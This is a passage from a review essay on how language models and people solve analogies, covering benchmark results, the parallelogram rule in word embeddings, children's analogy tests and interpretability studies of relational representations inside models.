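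The irrelevant row lowered accuracy by about the same amount for people and models on the same items, which is rare. Unrelated words lowered the models' accuracy more. Most people realised that the words meant nothing and ignored them, whereas the models seem to have kept treating them as meaningful, even though they could solve the puzzle without words. The size of the gap is uncertain because only eight students saw this version, and another six saw it with the rows also reordered. People also did worse when only the last word was unrelated, with accuracy about 50 points lower than with no words.

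In another condition, solvers needed the words as well as the drawings to work out the answer. "Torso" is paired with V, "shirt" with V#V, and "head" with M, and the solver has to draw "hat". The answer is M#M, because a hat goes on a head as a shirt goes on a torso. Someone who looked only at the drawings would have a one in four chance of getting it right. People and Claude 3 scored about 70%, while GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scored about 35%.

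The second set of puzzles depended on properties of single things. For example, a horse might go with four asterisks and an ant with six exclamation marks, where the number of characters matches the number of legs and the type of character shows whether the animal is a mammal. Claude 3 did not differ significantly from people on any of these puzzles. GPT-4 matched people when it only had to choose the right character, but scored 20% to 30% when it also had to produce the right number of characters. Musker and colleagues attribute this to poor counting, which supports Webb and colleagues' general point that a model can fail an analogy for reasons that have little to do with analogy.

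### Distractors that suggest another rule

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) used similar puzzles to test how a problem's presentation affects small models. Its benchmark, CogLoadBench, includes an analogy task in which pairs of words come with short codes. In one item, "nevada" has the code `ho` and "las vegas" has `!ho`, while "texas" has `hi` and "houston" has `!hi`. The model is told that "new york" has the code `go` and must give the code for "buffalo", which is `!go`. The prompt lists three possible rules: put an exclamation mark in front, put a hash sign at the end, or add square brackets.

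The researchers added distractors, which were examples that followed a different rule. In one condition, the distractors came from another subject, such as animals or colours. In the other, they came from the same subject as the question, such as states and cities. Across five models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, average accuracy was 52.3% with the dissimilar distractors and 21.0% with the similar ones.

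This looks like a large drop in accuracy caused by surface features, but the distractors also suggest a competing rule. A model that copied the rule from a similar example would still be reasoning from a relation, though from the wrong example. The subject may also be the only clue to which examples share the question's rule, because the prompt template only labels the two lines of each pair. That clue is gone when every example is about states and cities. Choosing at random among the three rules would give about 33%, so at 21.0% the models were probably often following the distractors.

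The other tasks in CogLoadBench support this reading. Similar distractors lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 87.8% to 79.7%, but raised it from 93.8% to 97.8% on a task that required following a chain of named substances or objects, where the names in the question identified the chain to follow. Similarity lowered accuracy when it made it unclear which information to use, but not when something else made that clear.

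A fairer test of surface similarity would give the similar distractors the same rule as the target, or no rule. It would also need stronger models, because even with no distractors, the five models averaged only 75.5% on the analogy task, and two solved little more than half the items.

### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI

The studies of altered alphabets used models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell left the testing of models trained to reason at length to later work. Such models can write out a list and check each letter's neighbours before answering, which is roughly what GPT-4 needed code to do. The earlier failures are therefore a poor guide to how reasoning models would perform.

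In *LingOly-TOO*, which tests newer models, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise the spelling in linguistics puzzles so that a model has to work out a language's rules instead of relying on what it already knows of the language. They argue that such knowledge often inflates leading models' scores on reasoning problems.

The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so the solver has to discover the rules by playing. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games, which people could solve with no prior knowledge.

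Scores have risen quickly since then. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes results from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up. Current models can evidently find and use rules in material they have not seen before, so they are unlikely to fail on a shuffled alphabet for the reasons GPT-3 did.

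Resemblance did contribute to some of the earlier failures. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models mistaking new games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, because part of the screen looked similar. They then wasted moves on actions suited to the familiar game. This is close to a surface match, but the analysis relies on reading records of the models' play and doesn't compare games that look misleading with games that don't.

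Models can also reach correct answers by relying on surface features, which accuracy scores alone would not reveal. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) asked models to state the rule behind each answer on ConceptARC, a simpler set of grid puzzles. The best models' rules often relied on superficial features of the grids and captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did.

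For the same reason, an ARC-AGI score doesn't measure how much worse a model does when surface resemblance points to a wrong answer instead of the right one. The tests don't include matched versions of each puzzle that differ in this way. A low score could come from poor exploration or planning, and GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up affects the result. To measure the effect of resemblance, a researcher could give one game two appearances, one borrowed from a familiar game with the same rules and one from a familiar game with different rules, and compare how well a model plays each version.

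## What guides a model's answer to "A is to B as C is to what"?

Word associations are little help with letter puzzles but often help with word analogies. In "Man is to woman as king is to what?", the answer "queen" fits the relation and is also associated with "king". Researchers call the three given words A, B and C, and the answer D. A model could find D by working out how A is related to B, or it could pick a word close to C and still be right much of the time.

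### The parallelogram rule

In 1973, the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson proposed that people represent concepts as points in a mental space, and the relation between two concepts as the step from one point to the other. To complete an analogy, a person takes the step from A to B and repeats it from C:

D = C + B − A

The four points form a parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson tried the rule on a small set of animal names. Forty years later, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the same arithmetic solved some analogies with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, even though nobody had trained the embeddings on analogies.

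Suppose that each word has only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender, with man at (1, 1), woman at (1, 2), king at (5, 1) and queen at (5, 2). Then:

king + woman − man = (5, 1) + (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (5, 2)

This is exactly where queen is. Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a clear meaning.

The rule gets relations from the positions of the words, so people don't have to write them down, as they do for SME. But each relation is a step between two words, so the rule cannot represent a higher-order relation, such as the causal link between the sun's attraction and the planet's orbit.

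### Why the answer is often C

The calculation rarely gives the exact position of a word, so a program returns the closest one. If queen were at (6, 3) instead, the calculation would still give (5, 2), which is 1 unit from king and 1.4 from queen, so the program would answer "king".

In general, the rule lands closer to D than to C only if

cos θ > |D − C| / (2 · |B − A|)

where θ is the angle between the two steps and the bars stand for length. If the steps are equally long, their directions have to be within 60 degrees of each other. In the example, the step from king to queen is 2.24 units long and the step from man to woman is 1 unit, so the right-hand side is 1.12. No cosine is that large. The same condition applies when a program uses cosine similarity and every word's vector has length 1.

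Early tests hid this problem because they excluded A, B and C as answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them, the closest word was C in 93% of cases and B in another 5%. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, traced the failure to the steps between the paired words, which differed too much from pair to pair for the arithmetic to work.

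Linzen notes that a person would also avoid repeating a word from the question. But once a program excludes C, it may find D simply because D is the next closest word. He therefore tested a rule that ignored A and B and returned the closest word to C. For plurals, such as "banana" and "bananas", this rule was right 70% of the time. Reversing the step, C − (B − A), still gave the right plural 45% of the time.

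The parallelogram rule did better than these shortcuts in every category. It was 60% accurate overall, compared with about 24% for choosing the closest word to C. The steps therefore contained some information about relations, but much less than the overall accuracy suggested. Petersen and colleagues cite later work in which the rule was less accurate when the two words in a pair were less similar.

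### Human answers

People's answers may also depend on closeness to C. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, asked people to complete more than 850 word analogies in their own words, with about 30 answers to each. They then used three rules to rank every word in vocabularies of two to three million:

- **Parallelogram:** how close the word is to C + B − A.
- **Similarity to C:** how close the word is to C.
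- **Nearest neighbour:** how close the word is to C if A is closer to B than to C, and otherwise how close it is to B.

A good rule should give high ranks to the words people answered with. Among answers that the first two rules ranked differently, similarity to C gave the better rank to 54% of them with one set of embeddings and 57% with another. The parallelogram rule was at least as good at predicting the most common answer to each question, but worse at predicting the full range of answers.

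Participants may have settled for an easy association because they felt rushed or confused, so Peterson and colleagues asked other people to rate how similar the relations in two given pairs were. If the parallelogram rule is right, ratings should be high when the step from the first word to the second points the same way in both pairs. The rule predicted ratings well for pairs of an agent and its instrument, such as farmer and tractor, but failed for synonyms and opposites.

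Some ratings also depended on which pair came first. People rated "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run" 4.76 out of 7 on average in that order and 2.36 in the reverse order. Anger makes people unwilling to smile, much as exhaustion makes them unwilling to run. But someone who starts with the second pair may think that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in the first. A single fixed step between two words can't represent both relations. This is a bigger problem for embeddings that give each word one position than for language models, which adjust a word's representation to its context.

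### Models' answers compared with people's

In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Ella Liu and colleagues gave 846 of the same analogies to six models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model answered every analogy 40 times. The researchers then recruited 390 people to rate answers to the analogies that covered 20 types of relation, such as part and whole or cause and effect. The raters scored, from 1 to 7, how similar the relation between C and D was to that between A and B.

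Answers from five of the six models had higher average ratings than people's answers, though the largest lead, GPT-5-mini's, was only 0.18 points. Of 1,869 rated answers that only models gave, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same question. For "diary is to person as crown is to what?", models answered "monarch", which scored 4.00, while the best human answer, "king", scored 3.50. Each analogy had only eight to ten raters, so some of these higher scores may be due to chance.

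The models' advantage came from giving fewer weak answers. The most common answer to a question made up 64% of people's responses and 85% of models'. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model beat people and two did significantly worse. The settings for the four open models also excluded their least likely words, which would have removed some weak answers.

Raters favoured relations over association. They tended to prefer the models' answers when these fitted the parallelogram better than people's answers did. The models' advantage shrank slightly when their answers were closer to C. Raters also preferred less common words, but this did not explain the parallelogram's effect.

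These results describe the models' answers, not how the models produced them. Liu and colleagues measured the fit to the parallelogram in GloVe, a set of embeddings separate from the models. The fit in the models' own representations predicted ratings much more weakly.

### Why similarity to C still predicted answers best

Similarity to C was the best predictor, by mean rank, of which answers people and models gave, although raters did not rate answers more highly for being similar to C. In a vocabulary of about 2.2 million words, the parallelogram rule ranked models' answers an average of 13,355 places lower than similarity to C did, and people's answers an average of 27,264 places lower.

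A few bad misses can dominate a mean rank. Suppose one rule ranks 99 answers tenth and one answer millionth, while another ranks all 100 answers hundredth. The first rule's mean rank is about 10,010 and the second's is 100, even though the first was closer for 99 of the 100 answers. In the actual data, 1% of answers accounted for half of the parallelogram rule's mean rank for people and 80% of it for models. The parallelogram rule found more of the answers near the top of the list, and similarity to C overtook it only after the 33rd word for people and the 80th for models.

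Peterson and colleagues suggested that people fall back on similarity because it is easier. Liu and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because models show the same pattern without being rushed. They propose that most good analogies, like the one with "queen", have both surface and structural similarity. When the relation is unclear, a word close to C is a reasonable guess.

If they are right, similarity to C could predict a model's answers well even if the model never used it. A model that did rely on similarity to C would also often give answers that fit the relation. Predicting free answers from embeddings therefore can't show whether a model used association or the relation unless the two lead to different answers.

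Liu and colleagues also used other word pairs to adjust GloVe to fit the parallelogram rule better. The rule's first choice then matched 13.0% of models' answers, up from 6.3%, and 9.8% of people's, up from 4.8%. But the correlation between the rule's predictions and the ratings rose only from 0.16 to 0.24, so the rule still left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

### Analogies written for children

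Multiple-choice questions can include wrong answers that are associated with C. The answer to "Horse belongs to stable as chicken belongs to what?" is "coop", but young children often answer "egg". In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Stevenson, ter Veen and colleagues (2023) used 622 questions from a Dutch educational game that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had played. Each question had five options, all associated with C.

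The six models scored between seven-year-olds and 11-year-olds. GPT-3 and XLM-V, a model trained on 116 languages, were among the best, with 55% and 56%. The researchers then changed the questions to test how much these two relied on association.

With A and B removed, GPT-3 still chose the right answer 33% of the time and XLM-V 28%, compared with 20% for guessing. On the questions the models missed without A and B, their accuracy with the full analogy was about the level of ten-year-olds. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers excluded questions based on the models' correct answers but not the children's.

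One test swapped B and C, so "key is to keyboard as page is to what?" became "key is to page as keyboard is to what?" The answer is "book" either way, but the wrong options, such as "paper" and "title", are related to "page" but not to "keyboard". The parallelogram rule gives the same result for both versions because C + B − A equals B + C − A. GPT-3 scored 50% and XLM-V 49%, slightly below their scores on the original version.

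The researchers then took swapped questions that both models had answered correctly and replaced the wrong options with words associated with the new third word. For "keyboard", these were "computer", "typing", "pc" and "piano". GPT-3 got 13 of 34 such questions right, and XLM-V got 10.

The new wrong answer choices provide the best evidence that the models rely on association, because the question and the right answer stayed the same. But the drop is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had selected questions that both models got right, some perhaps by luck, and had left out any that the models could still answer from the third word alone.

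### Newer models on the same questions

Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) published an updated version of the study under the same title, with newer models, 855 questions and 120 adults. The table shows results for five of the eight models. The last two columns include only questions that the model missed when given C without A and B.

| Model | Full analogy | C only | Full analogy, questions missed with C only | 12-year-olds on those questions |
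|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% | 40% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% | 49% |
| Command-R | 57% | 42% | 50% | 53% |

The best three models found the answer from C alone about 60% of the time, and adults did so 57%. Being able to guess an answer by association with C doesn't show that a person or a model ignores A and B when they are available. Familiarity with the questions could also raise these scores. Stevenson and colleagues left out GPT-4 because it solved more than 70% of the questions from C alone, and they suspected that their earlier tests had exposed the questions to it.

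The fourth column is more informative. Claude correctly answered 80% of the 343 questions it had missed when it saw only C. The options were the same, so apart from random variation between attempts, the improvement must have come from seeing A and B. The three best models did far better than 12-year-olds on these questions, so the 2023 conclusion that models solve analogies by association, as children do, doesn't fit them well.

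Seeing A and B can help a model even if it doesn't use the relation between them, because it could look for a word close to both B and C. Linzen tested this shortcut with embeddings, and it was right about 31% of the time, compared with 60% for the full parallelogram rule.

Johnson and colleagues also tested whether accuracy fell when a wrong option was closer to C than the right answer was. Accuracy fell for children and for every model except Claude, which showed no significant effect. The comparison was between different questions, so other differences between them could have contributed to the effect.

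Analogies between distant subjects test something other than association with C. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) reports that four open models were 30% to 40% less accurate on difficult sets of analogies than on easy ones. "Blindness is to sight as deafness is to what?" is easy, while "blindness is to sight as poverty is to what?" is harder. Association with C can't easily explain this difference, because "wealth" is about as strongly associated with "poverty" as "hearing" is with "deafness". The relation may be easier to find when both pairs are about the senses. People also find distant analogies harder, and the difficult sets included questions from a college entrance exam, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure how much the models rely on association.

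### When every option is valid

In *From Prototypical to Relational*, Das and Balke (2025) wrote 1,210 questions in which all four options, including those counted as wrong, had the same basic relation as the first pair. One question asks which pair is most like "Washington : United States" and offers four other capitals with their countries: Seoul and South Korea, Moroni and Comoros, Kingstown and Saint Vincent, and Ottawa and Canada.

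Das and Balke scored each choice against three answer keys. In one, the answer was the pair that shared the most important relations with the first pair, such as being both the capital and the largest city. In another, it was the pair that appeared in the most similar sentences on Wikipedia. In the third, it was the most typical example, as measured by embeddings. For Washington, the answer was Seoul in the relational key and Ottawa in the typicality key. GPT-4.1 also chose Ottawa.

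| Model | Shared relations | Similar sentences | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 40% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 42% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24% | 48% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29% | 44% | 48% |

Random choices would match each key 25% of the time. Das and Balke conclude that models rely on typical examples and superficial associations instead of relations. The results suggest that models prefer well-known examples when several answers are valid. But a model that chose Ottawa could have understood that Washington is a capital, since that relation doesn't distinguish between the options.

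The relational key is also a questionable standard. GPT-4.1 listed the relations within each pair, and the researchers scored an option by adding up, over every relation r that it shared with the first pair,

importance of r in the first pair × importance of r in the option

Every importance score is positive, so each extra shared relation raises the total, whether or not the relations are connected. Under structure-mapping theory, a connected system of relations would make a better analogy than a longer list of separate facts, so a model could choose a different answer from the one in this key and still be following structure. Das and Balke compared GPT-4.1's importance rankings with those of experts for 12 pairs, but that doesn't establish which option people would consider the best analogy.

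### Changing only A

Replacing the wrong options can show whether association pulls a model away from the right answer. A complementary test would keep B, C and the options the same and change only A:

- Big is to small as hot is to what?
- Tiny is to small as hot is to what?

Suppose a model is asked "Big is to small as hot is to what?" and "Tiny is to small as hot is to what?", and must choose "cold" or "warm" each time. The first answer is "cold", because big and small are opposites. The second is "warm", because small is a milder degree of tiny, as warm is of hot. A model that relied on words close to "hot", or to both "small" and "hot", would give the same answer both times and get only one right. To get both right consistently across many such pairs, a model would have to take account of how A is related to B.

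## Do language models represent relations internally?

A model that passed the test with "big" and "tiny" would have to be using A, but its answers would not show how. It might have a general representation of "opposite" that applies to any pair of words, or it might have learned separately how to continue many kinds of phrase. Similarly, a model that fails to complete "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to" may have failed to detect that Austen wrote *Persuasion*, or it may have detected this but failed to apply the same relation to *1984*. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

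### Reading activity and copying it

The models in these studies process text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, and these lists make up the model's internal activity. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last layer's list for the final token determines the probabilities for the next token.

A researcher trains a probe on a model's activity at some layer, collected for many labelled inputs, such as pairs of stories that are analogous or not. The simplest probe calculates w·h + b, where h is the activity as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It classifies a pair as analogous if the result is positive. If it also classifies new pairs correctly, the activity contains information that distinguishes the two kinds of pair. This is a correlation, so the model may not use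 that information, and the probe may be detecting some other difference between the pairs.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. In an example from *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), the first prompt contains the pairs hot–cold and big–small, then "clean". The second contains house–cold and eagle–small, then "clean", so its pairs have no consistent relation. If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second makes "dirty" more likely, that output can influence the answer. To test whether the model needs a head, researchers can disable it (ablation).

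### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues used several of these methods to investigate where word analogies go wrong in Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They kept only items that a model couldn't answer without the first pair, and for which it could complete both facts when given the relation, as in "The author of *1984* is". The remaining errors were therefore unlikely to come from missing knowledge. Qwen2.5-14B still got 1,122 of 2,600 analogies wrong.

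The researchers first blocked the final token from receiving information directly from one earlier position at a time. Blocking the first term, such as *Persuasion*, made little difference, probably because the activity at "Jane Austen" already included the relevant information from it. Blocking the second or third term in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. When the model's original answer was wrong, blocking the word "as" also had a large effect. These results are causal evidence of which positions matter, but they don't identify the information at those positions.

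To find out, Lee and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, copying the activity into a new prompt that led the model to describe it. The prompt contained examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with a placeholder for the activity. When they filled the placeholder with the activity from "Arthur Conan Doyle" in "*The Sign of Four* is to Arthur Conan Doyle", the model produced "author of".

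With this method, they could recover information about the second and third terms' attributes up to the mid-upper layers, whether or not the model solved the analogy. They recovered the relation much less often when the model answered wrongly. In the third term, information about the relation lasted into the upper layers.

The measure of attributes counted any description that named something closely connected with the term in Wikipedia, so it could include relations in Gentner's sense, such as the connection between Austen and one of her novels. The prompts for finding relations also supplied the other half of the pair. For the third term, this was the correct answer to the analogy, so the model could have worked out "author of" from *Don Quixote* and Cervantes while describing the activity. Supplying the other half wouldn't by itself explain the gap between right and wrong answers, but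 the analogies that models got wrong may have involved relations that were harder to name.

Lee and colleagues then tried to repair errors in analogies about authors, composers and official languages. They first replaced the opening pair with one from an analogy the model had solved, keeping the relation the same. If the model still failed, they copied activity from the second term to the word "as".

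| Share of errors fixed | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| By patching, among the remaining errors | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| In total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

For every 100 of Gemma-7B's errors, a new first pair fixed about 38. Patching fixed about 24 of the other 62, and 38 remained.

The errors fixed by a new pair suggest that the model had failed to extract the relation from the old pair. The errors fixed by patching suggest that the activity at the second term contained the relation, but too little of it reached the later tokens. Lee and colleagues contrast this with research on people, who mainly have trouble finding the relation and can apply it fairly easily once they find it.

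The patching figures are probably too high, because they come from whichever combination of layers worked best. The researchers also don't report a control in which they copied activity from a term with a different relation. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from supplying the right relation.

### Alignment between stories

To test stories, Lee and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of similar models. In each of 360 questions, the model chose between a story analogous to the original and a distractor that shared many nouns with the original. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the analogous story with the options in both orders, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct succeeded on 197 questions (55%).

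The researchers then gave this model the original story with either the analogy or the distractor and trained probes to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Probes in layers 20 to 30 averaged 82.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model represents analogical structure separately from shared words. But the distractors always had nouns similar to the original's, while the analogies had few entities in common with it, so a probe could have told the pairs apart by their overlap in wording alone. Ruling this out would require analogies that share nouns with the original and distractors that don't.

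Their other measure looks for matches between individual tokens:

alignment score = number of mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

Two tokens from different stories are a mutual best match if each one's activity is closer, by cosine similarity, to the other's than to that of any other token in the other story. In one analogy, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". If the shorter story has ten tokens and six have such a match, the score is 0.6.

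When the model chose correctly, the analogy had a higher alignment score than the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers, though the analogy scored slightly higher in the middle ones. Lee and colleagues show these differences in a graph without giving the values.

The pattern is interesting because shared nouns should help the distractor's tokens find matches. It is still a correlation, since the researchers didn't change the alignment to see whether the answer changed. The score also captures only part of structural alignment. It gives each token at most one partner, but it doesn't measure whether matching relations have matching arguments, which matters because someone could pair the right nouns and still confuse who did what to whom.

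### When a probe finds something else

McGovern and colleagues trained probes on the proverb stories, which include look-alikes among both the right and the wrong answers. A probe that just preferred less similar stories would therefore do badly. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the best probe had a mean average precision of 0.351, compared with 0.324 for the cosine similarity of the model's activations for the stories. No layer did much better than the others.

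The probes detected little information about which stories were analogous beyond their general resemblance. This doesn't contradict the 82.9% accuracy in Lee and colleagues' study, because that model was larger and processed both stories together. McGovern and colleagues had their model process each story alone, so the activity for one story couldn't reflect a comparison with another. They also kept the probes simple, since a more powerful probe might learn to solve the task instead of detecting information already in the activity, but a simple probe can miss information in a more complicated form.

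The probes seemed far more successful on parallel phrasing in Augustine's sermons. The best probe scored 0.93, while the model scored 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure that it can't use when it follows instructions.

Distance in the text offers a simpler explanation. Distance alone scored higher than the probe, and adding the model's activity raised that score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845. The model had processed each sermon as a whole, so its activity for a passage may have contained clues to where the passage was. The researchers removed such clues from the prompts by listing the passages in random order, so the probe may have used information that the prompted model didn't have. The probe had also learned from labelled examples. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 is therefore not good evidence that the model failed to use something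 it had represented.

### One relation in several formats

If a model represents the relation "opposite" itself, that representation should stay much the same when the question is in French or has multiple-choice answers. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They gave the models examples of antonyms, categories and translations in several formats. They measured whether each attention head's outputs were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations. They then added the outputs of the three heads that showed this most clearly and called the result a concept vector.

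Concept vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. A representation unaffected by the format would score 1. The model sometimes had the right concept vector but still gave a wrong answer, which also suggests that a model can detect a relation without applying it.

The researchers compared these with function vectors, which combine the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer when patched. Function vectors for multiple-choice questions were similar to one another even when the relations differed, so they contained information about the format as well as the relation.

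A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), extended the comparison to seven relations and four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the two methods' lists of the top 20 heads had at most four heads in common, so the heads that represented a relation most consistently across formats were mostly not the ones with the greatest effect on answers.

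To test whether either kind of vector could change an answer, they wrote prompts that mixed three pairs of English antonyms with two English-French translation pairs and ended with a new English word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added a vector from other antonym prompts. The table shows which token gained the most probability.

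| Format of the prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

As in this example, function vectors usually had a stronger effect when the format stayed the same, while concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects across formats. Adding the vector changed the answer, so these results are causal. They show that a model can respond to a concept vector, but they don't establish that it normally relies on one. In the 2025 study, concept vectors worked best when the researchers multiplied them by ten.

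That study found no comparable vector for "next" or "previous". The score for how well a head's output tracked the relation never exceeded 0.16, but reached 0.75 for the verbal relations. Llama 3.1 70B was still 98% accurate at naming the item before or after another in familiar lists, such as the days of the week, so it didn't need a shared representation to do this.

The model solved 35% of the letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and none once the researchers had moved ten or more letters. They used only 20 puzzles per alphabet, but the result suggests a reason for the failures with reordered alphabets. A model that handles "next" separately in each list it has learned would have nothing to apply to a new list. The method detects only representations that are similar in a fairly simple, linear sense, so it may have missed a more complicated one.

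### Attention heads that treat tokens as variables

A model might also represent the role a token plays separately from the token itself. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this with patterns of arbitrary tokens. Under the rule ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95% of such patterns correctly after two examples.

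Many of the study's conclusions come from comparing pairs of prompts like these:

| Rule | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

In both prompts, the examples end with the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest", and the answer is "ks". These final tokens play role A in the ABA prompt and role B in the ABB prompt. The researchers copied the activity at these positions from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If this activity represented only the tokens, the answer should stay the same, but if it represented their roles, the model should start to follow ABB and answer "ixe". Copying the early layers' activity moved the model's preference from "ks" towards "ixe".

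From this and related tests, Yang and colleagues identified three stages. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" represent each token's role in the pattern. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the examples to predict which role comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the token with that role in the unfinished pattern. The model needed these heads for the task. Disabling the most influential heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while the researchers had to disable almost all of the least influential heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

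The outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained some information about which tokens appeared, so the roles were not completely separate from the tokens. But a probe trained to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens was more than 98% accurate with entirely different ones, so at least part of the activity represented the rule in the same way regardless of the tokens.

The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (r = 0.86). Function vectors change with the question's format, so a representation can be independent of particular words but still depend on that format.

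Yang and colleagues found the three stages in all the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested, but the evidence was weak in GPT-2, which also did poorly on the task. The stages also appeared in letter puzzles and in analogies with synonyms and antonyms. In the verbal analogies, heads that mattered for one relation often did not matter for another, so the models may use the same general strategy without using one set of heads for all analogies. The ABA and ABB rules depend only on which tokens are the same, so a model could handle them without representing the connected causes that distinguish Karla's story from the eagle's.

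### Same answers, different mechanisms

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Melody Li and Taylor Webb, one of Yang's co-authors, later trained small networks from scratch to find out what makes such representations develop. They gave the networks ABA and ABB patterns, then replaced the activity for role A with the activity for role B, or the reverse. They measured how often the network switched to the answer the other rule would give.

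In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of tokens that appeared in only one role during training. Whatever the share, the networks were nearly always right on new patterns of the kind they had trained on. But swapping the activity changed 98% of answers when every token could play either role, and almost none when each token always had the same role. Networks trained with fixed roles could succeed by learning which tokens went with which role. When the researchers reversed those roles, fixed-role networks trained with only 100 tokens failed, although networks with much larger vocabularies did not.

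This is direct evidence that equally accurate networks can work differently inside, and that varied training material makes networks more likely to represent roles. Even networks with no attention heads developed such a representation. The networks with attention heads showed only the first of the three stages found in the larger models and used another method to produce the answer. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* likewise reports that whether analogical reasoning develops in artificial tasks depends heavily on the training data, training method and model size.

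Li and Webb's main networks had about 90 million parameters, and the largest model that any of these studies examined internally had 72 billion. Patching and probing require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so McGovern and colleagues could only prompt those two. Both did far better than the small Llama models on the proverb stories. The low probe scores for a model with 1 billion parameters are therefore weak evidence about how models many times that size represent an analogy.

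## Which assumptions of the theory fail for distributed models?

Structure-mapping theory describes knowledge in symbols. REVOLVES-AROUND, for example, is a single symbol with two arguments, and a program can look up which object fills which role. A language model uses distributed representations, which spread each concept over many numbers, none of which represents the concept alone. The experiments on surface and structural similarity grew out of the symbolic theory, so their results may mean something different for a model that doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. Four assumptions are in doubt: that cases are encoded as predicates, that attributes differ from relations, that matching relations are identical, and that each item has at most one match.

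### Where do the predicates come from?

SME, the program that implements the theory, needs a list of statements about each case as input. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, reduce this to two requirements. Each statement must have an identifiable predicate, and there must be some way to tell which role each argument plays.

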